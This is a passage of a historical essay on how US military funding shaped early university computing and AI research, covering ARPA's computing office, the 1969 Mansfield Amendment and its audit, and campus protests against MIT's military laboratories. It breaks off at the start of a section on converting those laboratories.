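# How Limits on Military Research Funding Changed Where AI Research Was Done, and What That Suggests for AI Companies Today

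## Why did the US military pay for computing research?

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the current administration also calls the Department of War, paid for most of the early university research in computing and most of the early research in artificial intelligence (AI). Between 1969 and the mid-1970s, a law, budget cuts and protests against the Vietnam War disrupted this funding. In 2026 the DoD and AI companies are arguing over the terms of military work, and the earlier dispute is one of the few of its kind with a known outcome. The DoD's role in funding research grew out of the Second World War.

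### How the Navy became a science funder

During the war the government ran much of its scientific work through a civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Its head, the engineer Vannevar Bush, could go straight to the president. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, a history of government support for computer science, says this access protected the scientists' independence from the competing armed services. In 1945 Bush published a peacetime plan in which universities would do the country's basic research, meaning research aimed at understanding, with no specific application required. He thought scientists employed by government or industry would always face pressure for practical results. Under his plan, a single civilian agency would pay for basic research, including what the military needed, and the armed services would keep weapons research.

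The military paid partly because it had money and a working office when nobody else did. Congress didn't create a civilian agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), until 1950, and soon cut its funds. President Truman had signed the law creating the Office of Naval Research (ONR) on August 1, 1946, according to ONR's own *Naval Research Reviews* (1986). Harvey Sapolsky's *Science and the Navy* describes ONR as a "surrogate national science foundation" for the next four years and attributes this role largely to bureaucratic accident.

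ONR appointed scientists as program managers and let them choose the projects and people to fund. In computing, it supported mathematics, conferences and the building of machines. The Army and Air Force set up research offices on the same model. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, the government was investing $15 million to $20 million a year in the field by 1950, about three times what industry spent on computing research and development.

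The Office of Naval Research (ONR) would fund an expensive computing project for a few years on its scientific promise, but the largest sums came once someone identified a military use. The Whirlwind computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is an example. It began as part of a Navy flight simulator and grew into a general-purpose machine that could respond in real time. By 1949 it was taking nearly 65 percent of ONR's budget for mathematics research, and ONR planned to cut its annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000. Then George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired a committee on air defense, saw that Whirlwind could process radar reports of incoming bombers and persuaded the Air Force to take it on. The Air Force eventually spent $13.8 million on the machine, compared with ONR's $3.6 million. Whirlwind became the basis of SAGE, a network of 23 computerized air-defense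 centers, and its magnetic-core memory became the standard memory of commercial computers until the early 1970s.

The Cold War created many military uses for computers, especially in weapons design and command and control (the systems commanders use to receive information and direct their forces). Military agencies provided about 80 percent of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, the historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. Computers were expensive, and researchers had few other sources of funding.

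### ARPA and its computing office

The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 led the DoD to found the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) a year later to prevent further technological surprises. ARPA reported directly to the secretary of defense, which kept it out of the rivalries among the services. Its original mission was space, but the new civilian space agency, NASA, took that over almost at once, and ARPA turned to problems such as missile defense and detecting nuclear tests. Jack Ruina, who became director in 1961, was the first scientist in the job and valued technical merit above immediate military relevance.

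In 1962 Ruina set up the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) to fund computing. President Kennedy had called for better command and control, and computing also suited ARPA bureaucratically because no military service had yet claimed it. Ruina gave the office to J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to use computers interactively as aids to thought, at a time when most machines did numerical calculation. Licklider could run the office almost as he chose, since Ruina spent most of his time on missile defense. IPTO's directors could also choose their successors, and the next three (Ivan Sutherland, Robert Taylor and Lawrence Roberts) broadly kept to Licklider's vision.

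IPTO awarded money differently from the NSF at almost every step. NSF applicants, usually individual researchers, sent in proposals for other scientists to judge, and the NSF had to consider spreading its grants around the country. IPTO used no outside peer review. A program manager, often an academic on a two-year tour of duty, found a promising group and then had to convince only the directors of IPTO and ARPA. The grants were large, ran for several years and went to teams. Taylor could not remember ever funding an individual's work, and reasoned that individuals could find support elsewhere. Students could count on money lasting through a doctorate, and IPTO brought its researchers together every year to present results and argue about them.

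The National Research Council reports that within two years of its founding, IPTO was spending more on computer science research than all other federal agencies combined. The NSF also spent heavily on computing, but mostly on equipment and services for scientists in other fields. In 1967 the NSF's new computing office had a budget of $12.8 million, of which $11.3 million went to university computing services, leaving about $1.5 million for everything else. IPTO had spent $15 million in 1965. The NSF had hardly begun to do the work it would have had to take over from the military.

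The arrangement had weaknesses. While at ARPA, Licklider gave large sums to MIT. He then returned to MIT's faculty to run an ARPA-funded project, and later went back to ARPA. Communications of the ACM calls this perhaps "a little too cozy by modern standards", but credits ARPA with spectacular results in computer graphics, networking and time-sharing (a way for many people to use one computer at once). ARPA's method also did little to help newly trained researchers continue the same work at other universities. The field's money and best-known people were concentrated in a few places, which made it vulnerable if its one big sponsor withdrew support.

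### The main AI groups

Early AI research had both civilian and military funding. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and researchers from Bell Laboratories and IBM helped organize it. But IBM's interest declined, and an internal report from about 1960 opposed broad support for AI. The armed services were already paying for some small efforts. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote an early theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, almost entirely with Air Force money. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started under a verbal agreement with a military-funded electronics laboratory. The laboratory gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and they agreed to supervise some of its graduate students in exchange.

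IPTO turned these small efforts into a field. By the late 1960s four groups stood out:

- **MIT.** Minsky's group received its ARPA money through Project MAC, a program on time-shared computing that IPTO started in 1963. About a third of the project's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, or roughly $770,000 a year, with few specific objectives attached.
- **Stanford University.** McCarthy moved there and founded the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1963. An increase in IPTO's support in 1965 paid for better computers and five major team projects.
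- **Carnegie Mellon University**, called the Carnegie Institute of Technology until 1967. Newell and Simon had lived on Air Force and ONR grants until the early 1960s, when ARPA's support began to change the scale of the work.
- **Stanford Research Institute.** This contract research organization, then tied to the university, opened an AI center in 1966 under Charles Rosen. Its best-known product was Shakey, a mobile robot that could plan its own actions. The stated aim was machines that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment".

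It is easier to rank the groups by their dependence on ARPA than to measure that dependence, because much of the AI money came through larger programs. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. According to Haigh, most of that went to MIT and Stanford, and Carnegie Mellon reached a comparable standing only by the 1970s. The National Research Council lists Carnegie with MIT among IPTO's original centers, so the two histories differ on how early Carnegie came to depend on ARPA. In both, ARPA was the main funder of academic AI by 1970, and no other sponsor was close to replacing it.

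Historians disagree about whether military funding made the research itself military. Licklider told the DoD that AI was a key to advanced command and control. Yet the researchers felt free to follow their own interests, and Minsky argued that DoD money was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been. The historian Paul Edwards argues that military concerns with command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's vision. Haigh is inclined to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. Both views may be partly right, since a sponsor can leave researchers' daily work alone and still decide which broad problems get funded.

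### Kinds of research, kinds of laboratory

The disputes that followed depended on the differences between basic research, applied research and weapons development, which people on all sides tended to blur. Basic research, in the sense Bush used, has no required application. Applied research seeks knowledge for a particular purpose, such as a better radar receiver. Weapons development produces a system for use in the field, such as SAGE. In the DoD's budget, category 6.1 meant research and category 6.2 meant "exploratory development", which is close to applied research. IPTO at first booked all its computing work as 6.1.

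Classified research is work whose content or results the government has ordered kept secret, and it can be basic or applied. A professor could publish all of their applied military work while a colleague's fairly abstract mathematics was classified. A university that banned classified research would therefore still allow unclassified military research.

The amount of basic research the military funded also depended on how one defined it. In Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, published in February 1970, the Pentagon research official Donald MacArthur said that if basic research meant "knowledge for knowledge's sake", the DoD did not have any. He counted work as basic if it produced knowledge that somebody else would use to solve a problem. The official estimate of DoD spending on basic and applied physics in fiscal 1969 was $236 million. MacArthur's own count of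 identifiable basic physics came to about $39 million, not far above the NSF's $32 million.

Laboratories differed as much as the research did. In a department laboratory, professors and their students work on grants, teach and normally publish their findings. A large contract laboratory is a separate organization with its own full-time staff, which a sponsor pays a university to run for a set purpose. The leading example in computing was Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT created in the early 1950s, at the Air Force's request, to work on air defense. It oversaw the construction of SAGE.

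The contrast was less sharp in practice than on paper. Lincoln's engineers had considerable freedom. One of them, Norman Taylor, recalled building a large computer memory without asking the steering committee, because "we just had a pocket of money that was for advanced research". Sutherland and Roberts both spent time at Lincoln before running IPTO. Project MAC fell between the two, since professors and students staffed it on campus while a single military sponsor paid for work on a scale that few departments could match.

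### Two objections in 1969

By 1969 this system had critics in Congress and on campus, who wanted different things. Mike Mansfield, the Montana Democrat who led the Senate majority, thought university scientists should not have to rely on the military for as much money as they got from the NSF, the agency Congress had created to fund them. Citing NSF figures, he said that under the fiscal 1970 budget request the DoD would support $311 million of the basic research that universities traditionally do, and the NSF $277 million. His remedy was section 203 of that year's defense authorization act, known as the Mansfield Amendment, which limited DoD research money to work with a direct and apparent relationship to a military function.

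Senator Mansfield said a "reasonable goal" would be to cut DoD funding of academic research to 25 percent of the NSF's by the end of fiscal 1971. With the NSF still at $277 million, DoD funding would have fallen to about $69 million, a cut of more than three-quarters. Congress could then raise the budgets of the NSF and other civilian agencies to make up the difference, or accept less academic research overall, which Mansfield said "would not be a national calamity". The title of an August 1970 speech by Mansfield, *Rechanneling the Public Resources for Basic Science Through the Civilian Agencies*, makes clear that the senator preferred the first option, which was close to what Bush had proposed in 1945.

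John Foster, the DoD's director of research and engineering, replied that the $311 million included a good deal of applied research, much of it classified, and that the DoD did not support more academic basic research than the NSF. He also argued that a civilian agency could not replace the DoD, because the military needed direct contact with scientists to spot useful results early and adjust its programs. The NSF, in his view, would be an "unnecessary and ineffective middleman". His point about the numbers has some merit, since the physics totals also varied widely with the definition used. But it does not fully answer Mansfield's complaint, because a university that relies on applied and classified contracts depends on the military at least as much as one that relies on basic research grants.

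Students and faculty who opposed the Vietnam War objected to military-funded research because they did not want their universities helping to fight it. At MIT the protests reached Minsky's laboratory, where programmers worked for a time behind locked doors and barricades, although their research was far removed from weapons.

Mansfield's rule threatened research without an obvious military use, whereas the protesters were angriest about research that had one, which the rule would protect. Some scientists welcomed the idea of less military influence. Physics Today reported that others worried that, to keep their funding, they would have to declare the military relevance of work they had always described as pure, and then defend that declaration to militant students.

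## How much university research did the Mansfield Amendment stop?

The Mansfield Amendment directly stopped very little university research. In the winter of 1969–70 the DoD's agencies checked about 6,600 projects against the new law and disqualified 434 of them. Those that held money from that year's budget accounted for about 2 percent of the DoD's basic research funds. Yet by the mid-1970s, DoD funding of university research had fallen by nearly two-thirds. The law probably contributed indirectly, but budget cuts and the military's own decisions seem to explain more of the fall.

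### How the agencies applied the law

Section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969) became law on November 19, 1969. Its single sentence barred the DoD from spending money authorized by the act on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress didn't define these terms.

In April 1970 Senator Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out how the DoD was carrying out the law. GAO's June report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970), is the fullest account of what happened.

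On December 2, 1969, the deputy secretary of defense told every service and agency to get a written relevance statement from a project's manager before starting or continuing the work. The statement had to describe the research, its purpose and the military function it served. Agencies had to end any project that served none. Foster, the DoD's research director, sent out instructions on December 29 but admitted that detailed criteria didn't exist yet. There were still none in April, when an official in Foster's office told the auditors that judging relevance was subjective and that there should be no specific criteria.

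So each agency interpreted the amendment in its own way. The Army office in Durham, North Carolina, handled the Army's university contracts in mathematics, the physical sciences and engineering. It decided that research would qualify if the Army could expect it to improve equipment for purposes such as surveillance, night vision or logistics. ONR gave its staff a list of nine functions, including navigation and weaponry, which they wrote into their project titles. ARPA officials thought they needed no list, because a clear description of the work would make its military function obvious. Service officials told the auditors that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant, so the hard part was deciding how relevant a project had to be.

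### What the services cut

GAO collected these results:

| Agency | Projects reviewed | Disqualified | Disqualified projects with fiscal 1970 money | Fiscal 1970 money involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 (4.1%) | 14 | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 (8.8%) | 134 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 (8.0%) | 72 | $3.9 million |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
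| Total | about 6,600 | 434 (6.5%) | 220 | $8.8 million |

The DoD had $379 million for basic research that year, so $8.8 million was about 2 percent. The immediate loss was smaller, because the services canceled only $2.2 million of that work. The other $6.6 million or so had already gone to the projects or was paying for work in the military's own laboratories.

The loss was larger over several years, because most projects received their money in installments, some for more than a decade, and a disqualified project also lost its future renewals. The 72 Air Force projects that held $3.9 million in fiscal 1970 had received nearly $19 million before that. If the 214 disqualified projects with no fiscal 1970 money would have cost as much per year, on average, as the other 220, which is a generous assumption, the annual loss would be about $17 million, still less than 5 percent of the basic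 research budget.

The services mostly let the work end gradually. The Navy allowed 157 of its 219 projects to continue until their contracts expired, and the 14 it ended early were equipment loans and similar arrangements that involved no money. The Air Force moved faster and planned to close 139 of its 151 projects by June 30, 1970.

Reviewers usually disqualified a project because a civilian agency was responsible for the subject or because the research was too far from any use. The Navy dropped its research on preventing tooth decay through diet after 14 years, saying that most sailors didn't serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force dropped a study of whistling swans in Chesapeake Bay that was meant to reduce collisions with aircraft. The auditors cited only one such collision, in 1962. The Air Force also stopped work on a rabies vaccine, which it considered a job for the civilian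 health agencies.

The Army's disqualified mathematics projects were closer to the kind of research that ONR had supported after the war. One extended the theory of Riemann surfaces, a 19th-century idea in pure mathematics, and had received about $289,000 over 16 years. The Army had funded it because other scientists rated the investigator highly, although the Army's laboratories said the work had no direct application to their needs.

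Physics and astronomy lost the most. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, on which it had spent a total of about $12 million, and closed the program. The Navy disqualified 29 of 52 nuclear physics projects. Among the projects the auditors examined in two other fields, it disqualified 47 of 200 in general physics and 13 of 31 in astronomy. In April 1970 it also ended its programs in fundamental physics and elementary particle physics. None of the disqualified projects that the auditors described was in computing.

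Reviewers often overruled one another. The Army's Durham office disqualified 78 of its 487 projects, 28 of which had current funding. Army headquarters then restored 14 of the 28 because it thought Durham had read the law too strictly. No other Army office had reported any irrelevant projects. In the Navy, six officials judged each project in turn, and each decision replaced the one before it. The scientific officers closest to the work disqualified only five of the 47 general physics projects that the Navy finally rejected, and none of the 13 in astronomy. The Chief of Naval Research suggested that senior reviewers were less enthusiastic about the projects than the people who ran them.

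Senior Air Force officials sometimes reinstated rejected projects. A special review team with no astronomers had rejected 88 astronomy projects, and one member's vote was enough to disqualify a project. The deputy for laboratories reinstated 73 of the 88, citing possible uses in communications and surveillance.

The outcome therefore seems to have depended on the reviewers at least as much as on the law. The review also gave senior officials a chance to redirect research. A DoD research official told the auditors that top management had never before looked closely at the research it was paying for. The Chief of Naval Research, for instance, wanted the Navy's nuclear physicists to work on controlled fusion instead of energy sources in the universe, and made decisions accordingly. Section 203 prompted that choice but didn't require it, and ARPA's results suggest that another official could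 have kept the same projects under the same wording.

### Why ARPA dropped nothing

ARPA, the main funder of academic computing, found all 403 of its projects militarily relevant, counting a project as relevant if it had one possible military application. Its review was simpler than the military services' reviews. Project managers and program directors wrote the relevance statements, sometimes with help from the contractors whose work was under review, and the director and deputy director read a sample.

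ARPA's director gave the House Armed Services Committee another explanation. In late 1967 and early 1968, soon after taking over, the director and deputy had reviewed every project in detail. They asked whether the work would make a real difference to the military, and if it wouldn't, they wanted it "strongly oriented toward defense". Section 203 therefore repeated a standard that ARPA already applied, but the director testified that ARPA now had to put each project's relevance in writing.

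If this is right, ARPA began turning toward military usefulness about two years before the amendment, and accounts that trace the turn to the amendment are mistaken. But the director had a reason to tell Congress that the agency had complied in advance. GAO's auditors were not fully convinced and listed a group of behavioral science projects whose military connection looked doubtful. One, which had received $653,000, tried to forecast wars and alliances from national attributes such as wealth and size. The auditors thought it might suit the State Department better. The most expensive project on the list was a computing project at MIT and Harvard.

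### Project Cambridge

Project Cambridge, also called the Cambridge Project, was a plan to build computer tools for social scientists. Most researchers at the time submitted a job to a computer and waited hours or days for the result. The project's software would let them ask a question, see the answer at once and base the next question on it. Its main promoters were the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and Licklider, who was by then back at MIT. A critical article in The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, traced the idea partly to a rented IBM computer that would become a financial burden to MIT in late 1968 unless someone found a new grant.

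The money came from ARPA's behavioral science office. The auditors didn't name the project, but the purpose and two universities they described match this one. They reported that ARPA had provided about $4.1 million and planned to provide another $5.5 million. The expected total of nearly $9.6 million was more than the fiscal 1970 funding for all 220 disqualified projects combined, although it covered several years. The Crimson reported a lower total of $7.7 million over five years.

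ARPA's relevance statement ran to four pages. It began with the DoD's need to train thousands of people, assign them to more than 2,000 military specialties and predict the effects of a change in policy without trying it out. It then listed examples of what the tools might do for the military:

- retrieve a map of harbors with their depths
- manage an inventory of millions of spare parts
- search ten years of reports on missile sites for patterns that could have predicted the Cuban missile crisis
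- work out why a few pilots in the Korean War shot down many enemy aircraft while others shot down none
- plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes within a few hours

These were possible DoD uses for the finished tools, which could have served many civilian purposes just as well. Under the same project, six Harvard Business School professors developed a simulated market for 750 students to use in a management game.

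The auditors objected because the project's main purpose was to develop methods that might later help with military or nonmilitary problems, and they did not think the military was responsible for improving the tools of behavioral science. The NSF seemed a more suitable sponsor because Congress had directed it in 1968 to support computer methods for research and education. But GAO could only advise, and ARPA continued to fund the project.

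Opposition at Harvard began before the law passed. Hollander and Magalif (1969), in *175 March Into Univ. Hall, Protest Project Cambridge*, describe a peaceful march into the dean's office that September. The radical group Students for a Democratic Society argued that Project Cambridge was a cover for counterinsurgency research, and that the government could use its data to estimate how many police it would need to put down a ghetto rebellion, or even to plan a coup abroad.

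Faculty opponents made more modest arguments. Two Harvard committees had voted, 5–3 and 11–8, for the university to join MIT as an official sponsor of the Cambridge Project. Magalif (1969) pointed out in *Faculty Had to Fight to Discuss Defense-Tied Cambridge Project* that the dean who chaired the first committee led a division that got over 60 percent of its research money from the DoD. Some critics also argued that if the project was basic research, the DoD could no longer legally fund it under section 203. The historian John Womack said that Harvard's involvement "may amount to collusion" in evading the law. Everett Mendelsohn, a historian of science, worried about the university's independence because people are "much less willing to goad an agency which is supporting them".

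Harvard did not join the Cambridge Project. Magalif reports in *Harvard Rejects Alliance With Cambridge Project* that on January 6, 1970, the professor who led Harvard's participants withdrew the request for official representatives, and in return opponents withdrew a resolution against joining. Individual professors remained free to take part. Within months, 42 social and behavioral scientists at Harvard had received $434,728 from the project, The Harvard Crimson reported, and the DoD had justified the project to Congress as potentially related to personnel management.

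At MIT the project had official status and a central staff. John Klensin, who was responsible for its core software, recalled employees who worked on the project by day and picketed it by night. In *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*, a 2018 post to an internet history mailing list, Klensin firmly stated that the project did no classified research. ARPA staff put far more effort into explaining possible military uses after the amendment, but Klensin (2018) wrote that "the explanations changed more than the actual work".

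Klensin was writing almost fifty years later in defense of a project he had helped to run, but a critic at the time also found that it had carried on much as planned. Lennihan (1971) reported in *Social Science for Social Control?* that the project was still receiving about $1.5 million a year from the DoD and that Harvard was as deeply involved as if it had joined. Almost none of the counterinsurgency studies that the protesters had found in the original proposal had taken place under the project.

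Lennihan didn't find this reassuring. General methods for finding patterns in documents or modeling a crisis would be more useful to the DoD than any single study of peasant revolts, and they were harder to protest against because they seemed neutral. A member of one of the project's advisory committees said that having an intermediary also made people comfortable, because Harvard professors never had to meet anyone in uniform.

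### Military purposes at Stanford

Most DoD contracts were smaller and attracted less attention. *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers, *Science*, 1974) is the best study of them at a single university. Stanton Glantz, Norm Albers and colleagues in a student-initiated course examined all 111 DoD contracts active at Stanford on February 9, 1971. Of these, 96 were for research, worth $12.6 million, and 15 were for development, worth $1.5 million. The group compared the professors' descriptions of their work with those that DoD staff had filed in a central database, and matched all but six of the research contracts to published military objectives.

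One study concluded that the amendment "did not significantly affect the nature of DOD sponsored work at Stanford". Most of the contracts were older than the law and already met its test of military relevance. The law did affect the paperwork, where the military's description of a project could differ sharply from the researchers' own. In one case the Army described a study of disordered semiconductors as relevant to night-vision equipment, but the scientist in charge said that "absolutely no connection" existed between the two. The Army official who monitored the contract stood by the description, and the Army Research Office's chief scientist said that whether research is basic depends on who is judging it.

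The DoD conceded that there was "some truth" in the claim that the amendment had provoked the differences. But Glantz and Albers argued that officials were now writing down military purposes that had been there all along, rather than inventing them to satisfy Congress. The services received between four and ten proposals for each one they could fund, so they could pick the work that suited their needs and leave the scientists alone.

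The Navy, for example, supported Stanford's superconducting particle accelerator even though most of the physics done with it had no apparent military use. It wanted the large, extremely cold refrigerator that the accelerator required, because the same technology could make radar and electronic warfare equipment more compact and efficient. This is good evidence that a sponsor can shape a field without interfering in laboratories.

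The study is a limited test of section 203. Critics of military funding conducted it to show that the military knew what it was buying. More importantly, it included only contracts still active in February 1971, so it left out projects the services had already dropped and work that professors had decided not to propose. It shows that the surviving research changed little, as the audit and Project Cambridge would lead one to expect, but it can't show how much research disappeared.

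### Congress softens the wording

The strict test applied only to money authorized for fiscal 1970. Its replacement, section 204 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970), became law on October 7, 1970, less than a year after the original. A project no longer needed a "direct and apparent" relationship to a specific military function, only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation" in the opinion of the secretary of defense. A willing secretary could probably have approved almost any project under this wording. The new rule did cover more money, however, because it applied to DoD research funds from any act of Congress.

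Section 205, the next section of the 1970 law, was closer to Mansfield's original aim. In it, Congress gave its opinion that government support for basic research should increase and that a larger share of that support should go through the NSF, but provided no money.

DoD staff did not relax their approach after the amendment's wording was loosened. In 1976 a panel of the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the DoD, studied why relations with universities had deteriorated. In an account it admitted was oversimplified, the panel said the DoD had responded to the amendment by declaring all of its research relevant. The Defense Science Board's *Fundamental Research in Universities* (1976) describes two problems this caused for scientists. They had to think up military reasons for their work, or believed they did, because the reasons that DoD staff supplied were often "outrageously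 exaggerated". Colleagues and students could then attack them for doing military research, even when they had chosen the topic themselves and it was purely fundamental. Scientists had already worried about this in early 1970.

### What happened to the larger budget

*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) covers the whole decline, which was far larger than anything in the 1970 audit. It finds that DoD funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. As a result, universities had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research.

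The Defense Science Board's figures suggest a similar fall. The panel proposed a new program of $100 million a year, which it said would double the DoD's commitment to fundamental research in universities. This implies that the 1976 level was about $100 million, compared with the $311 million Mansfield had cited for the fiscal 1970 request. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different definitions and Foster had disputed Mansfield's.

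Early-career researchers who had DoD money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Some became more likely to patent, but innovation that drew on science still seems to have declined overall in the technologies the DoD had supported. The military lost as well. Fewer PhDs joined the defense industry, and in the technology areas most exposed to the cuts, defense patents that drew on science rose at first and then went into a long decline.

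Comparing DoD-supported scientists with their peers helps separate the effects of the DoD's retreat from those of anything that affected all young scientists. It can't separate the effects of section 203 from those of the budget cuts, because both affected the same scientists. Gross and his colleagues attribute the decline to "political pressures", which could include the law, the protests and Congress's general reluctance to spend.

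### Why the money fell

The best evidence on the early part of the decline comes from an interview with Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, in Physics Today's *DuBridge, McElroy, Daddario Comment on Budget Prospects* (April 1970). DuBridge said that the DoD's budget for university research was about $20 million lower in 1970 than in 1969 because Congress had cut it, and that projects affected by the Mansfield Amendment would make up perhaps $5 million of that. The DoD would have had to cut the $20 million even without the amendment. On his account, the size of the cut came from the appropriation, and the amendment affected which projects lost funding.

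Physics Today forecast that university research funding from two civilian agencies, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, would fall in fiscal 1971 along with the DoD's. Section 203 applied to neither agency, so it can't have caused those cuts. Inflation also reduced the value of research funding. The NSF planned to spend 13.3 percent more on physics in 1971 than in 1970, but that was only 3.6 percent more than in 1969, too little to cover the rise in costs.

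The services also hurt universities by choosing to protect their own staff first, which no law required. The same budget paid for the military's own laboratories and for outside research. The Defense Science Board found that when Congress approved less than the DoD had asked for, the services took most of the cut from outside research. These cuts made it hard to meet the DoD's policy of spending 70 percent of the money outside.

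It is harder to assess how much research the law discouraged, because nobody recorded the proposals that professors decided not to write. The Defense Science Board blamed the break mainly on academic opposition to the Vietnam War and said the amendment had aggravated it. The panel also thought DoD managers' continuing "overkill" over relevance had pushed the research toward short-term, applied work. Its members were experienced, but they relied on anecdotes from a few institutions, deliberately avoided a wider survey and didn't look at ARPA's university programs. All three services told the panel they saw no problem.

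In August 1971, long after the review, DoD officials told the Stanford group that they still received at least four proposals for every one they could accept. This suggests that the chill's main effect was not to drive scientists away, at least in the fields Stanford covered, where money was scarcer than applicants. But the best scientists, who could find support elsewhere, may have been the first to stop applying, and the Defense Science Board did report that fewer first-rate fundamental scientists were willing and able to advise the DoD. Projects could also have drifted toward topics that were easier to justify. Neither change would show up in a count of proposals or canceled contracts.

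The amendment seems to have come in the middle of the decline and made a bad relationship between the DoD and universities worse. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* reports that George Gamota, a DoD research official who had been executive secretary to the 1976 panel, later described the relationship as strong "up through the early sixties" and placed the trouble in the mid-1960s and early 1970s. ARPA's review of 1967 and 1968 fits that chronology. Even on the generous estimate above, the amendment's direct effect was a few percent of the basic research budget. The rest of the two-thirds came from a mix of budget cuts, inflation, the services' priorities and the chill, and the surviving evidence doesn't allow a precise division.

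### What the NSF picked up

Mansfield had wanted civilian agencies to take over the research that the military gave up, but Congress set up no procedure for transferring projects. William McElroy, the NSF's director, told Physics Today that the agency had asked for $10 million in fiscal 1971 to allow for new proposals. Researchers whose projects the DoD had dropped would have to compete on the same terms as everyone else.

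The $10 million was slightly more than the disqualified projects' fiscal 1970 funding, so in principle it could have covered them. But it also had to support scientists who had lost funding from NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission or been affected by the DoD's general cuts. DuBridge had put the DoD's shortfall alone at $20 million. Mansfield's own target for DoD funding of academic research would have required the civilian agencies to find about $240 million.

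Even the $10 million was uncertain, because the year before, the president had asked for about $500 million for the NSF and Congress had appropriated $438 million. GAO's auditors welcomed the larger request for fiscal 1971, which they thought would make a balanced research program possible. It was the right kind of remedy but much too small for the decline that followed.

### Recent cuts to federal grants

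Recent cuts to civilian research also seem to be affecting young scientists most. In March 2025, after disruptions to American science funding, three economists surveyed 916 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in 770 biomedical laboratories at 134 US institutions (Agarwal, *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*). *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that barely half of the respondents said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points.

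The survey measured intentions, and people who say they will leave often stay. The study by Gross and his colleagues is stronger evidence because it tracks what scientists did after the DoD withdrew, but it mostly covers physical scientists and engineers in a very different job market. Together, the two studies make it more plausible that funding cuts push young researchers out of universities.

Research on grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) terminated in 2025 also found that the terminations disproportionately affected early-career researchers, including graduate students. They also disproportionately affected women, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (2026). Women's grants were smaller on average, were more often training awards, and had a larger share of their money unspent when the NIH canceled them. The researchers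 did not measure long-term effects on careers, as CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* points out.

The NIH ended these grants partway through, whereas in 1970 the Navy let most of its disqualified projects run to the end of their contracts. A scientist who lost support under section 203 often had some months to look for another sponsor, though by then most other sponsors were cutting back too.

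## Which laboratories did campus protest separate from their universities?

Campus protest led MIT to give up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles and spacecraft, and Stanford to give up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Military work continued at both. MIT renamed the Instrumentation Laboratory after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and it went on to design guidance for the Trident and MX nuclear missiles. Many of the protesters had instead asked the universities to keep the laboratories and convert them to civilian work.

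### MIT's two special laboratories

The Instrumentation Laboratory grew out of Draper's teaching on aircraft instruments in the early 1930s. It specialized in inertial guidance, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track a vehicle's motion so that it can steer without outside signals. The laboratory designed the guidance for the Navy's Polaris missile and the Apollo spacecraft. At the peak of Apollo it had more than 2,000 employees, half of them on NASA contracts. MIT's other "special laboratory," Lincoln, by then worked on radar, satellite communications and other military electronics.

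According to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*, the two laboratories accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million that MIT spent on research in fiscal 1969. MIT received $108 million a year from the DoD, more than any other university, and only $17 million of that went to research on campus. If the two laboratories got the rest, the DoD paid for about three-quarters of their work. MIT's administrators had almost no say in which projects the laboratories took on.

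The protesters concentrated on Poseidon, a Navy missile that could aim each of its several warheads at a different target. The Instrumentation Laboratory was designing its guidance system. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), a history that the laboratory itself published, describes a fairly good-humored start to the protests. When students planned to march on the laboratory in April 1969, Draper met them and invited a group to lunch, and the march turned into an open-air discussion.

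A week later a student group, the Science Action Coordinating Committee, asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, for a moratorium on all weapons research. The group had helped organize a one-day research stoppage on March 4. Johnson refused and instead appointed a panel of 22 led by William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school. Its members included students, professors and staff from both laboratories. While the panel worked, MIT accepted no new classified projects but let existing military projects continue.

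The panel assumed that the laboratories would remain part of MIT. It advised them to start new programs on domestic and social problems and reduce their secret military work. It also advised them to reject projects "involving the actual development of a prototype weapons system", except in a grave national emergency. The panel wanted closer educational ties between the laboratories and the campus, and a standing committee to advise MIT's president on which projects to accept.

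Everyone on the panel thought Poseidon was now too close to a finished weapon for a university laboratory. They disagreed about the Instrumentation Laboratory's research on aircraft that could take off and land vertically. The majority defended it because such aircraft could carry passengers between cities and were still far from production. According to Time, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that governments would mainly use them to put down insurgencies. Both were possible uses of the same technology, so a rule based on a project's purpose would have been hard to apply. Two years later the Army was still paying for the work, and the laboratory still described civilian air transport as a future extension.

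### The attempt to convert them

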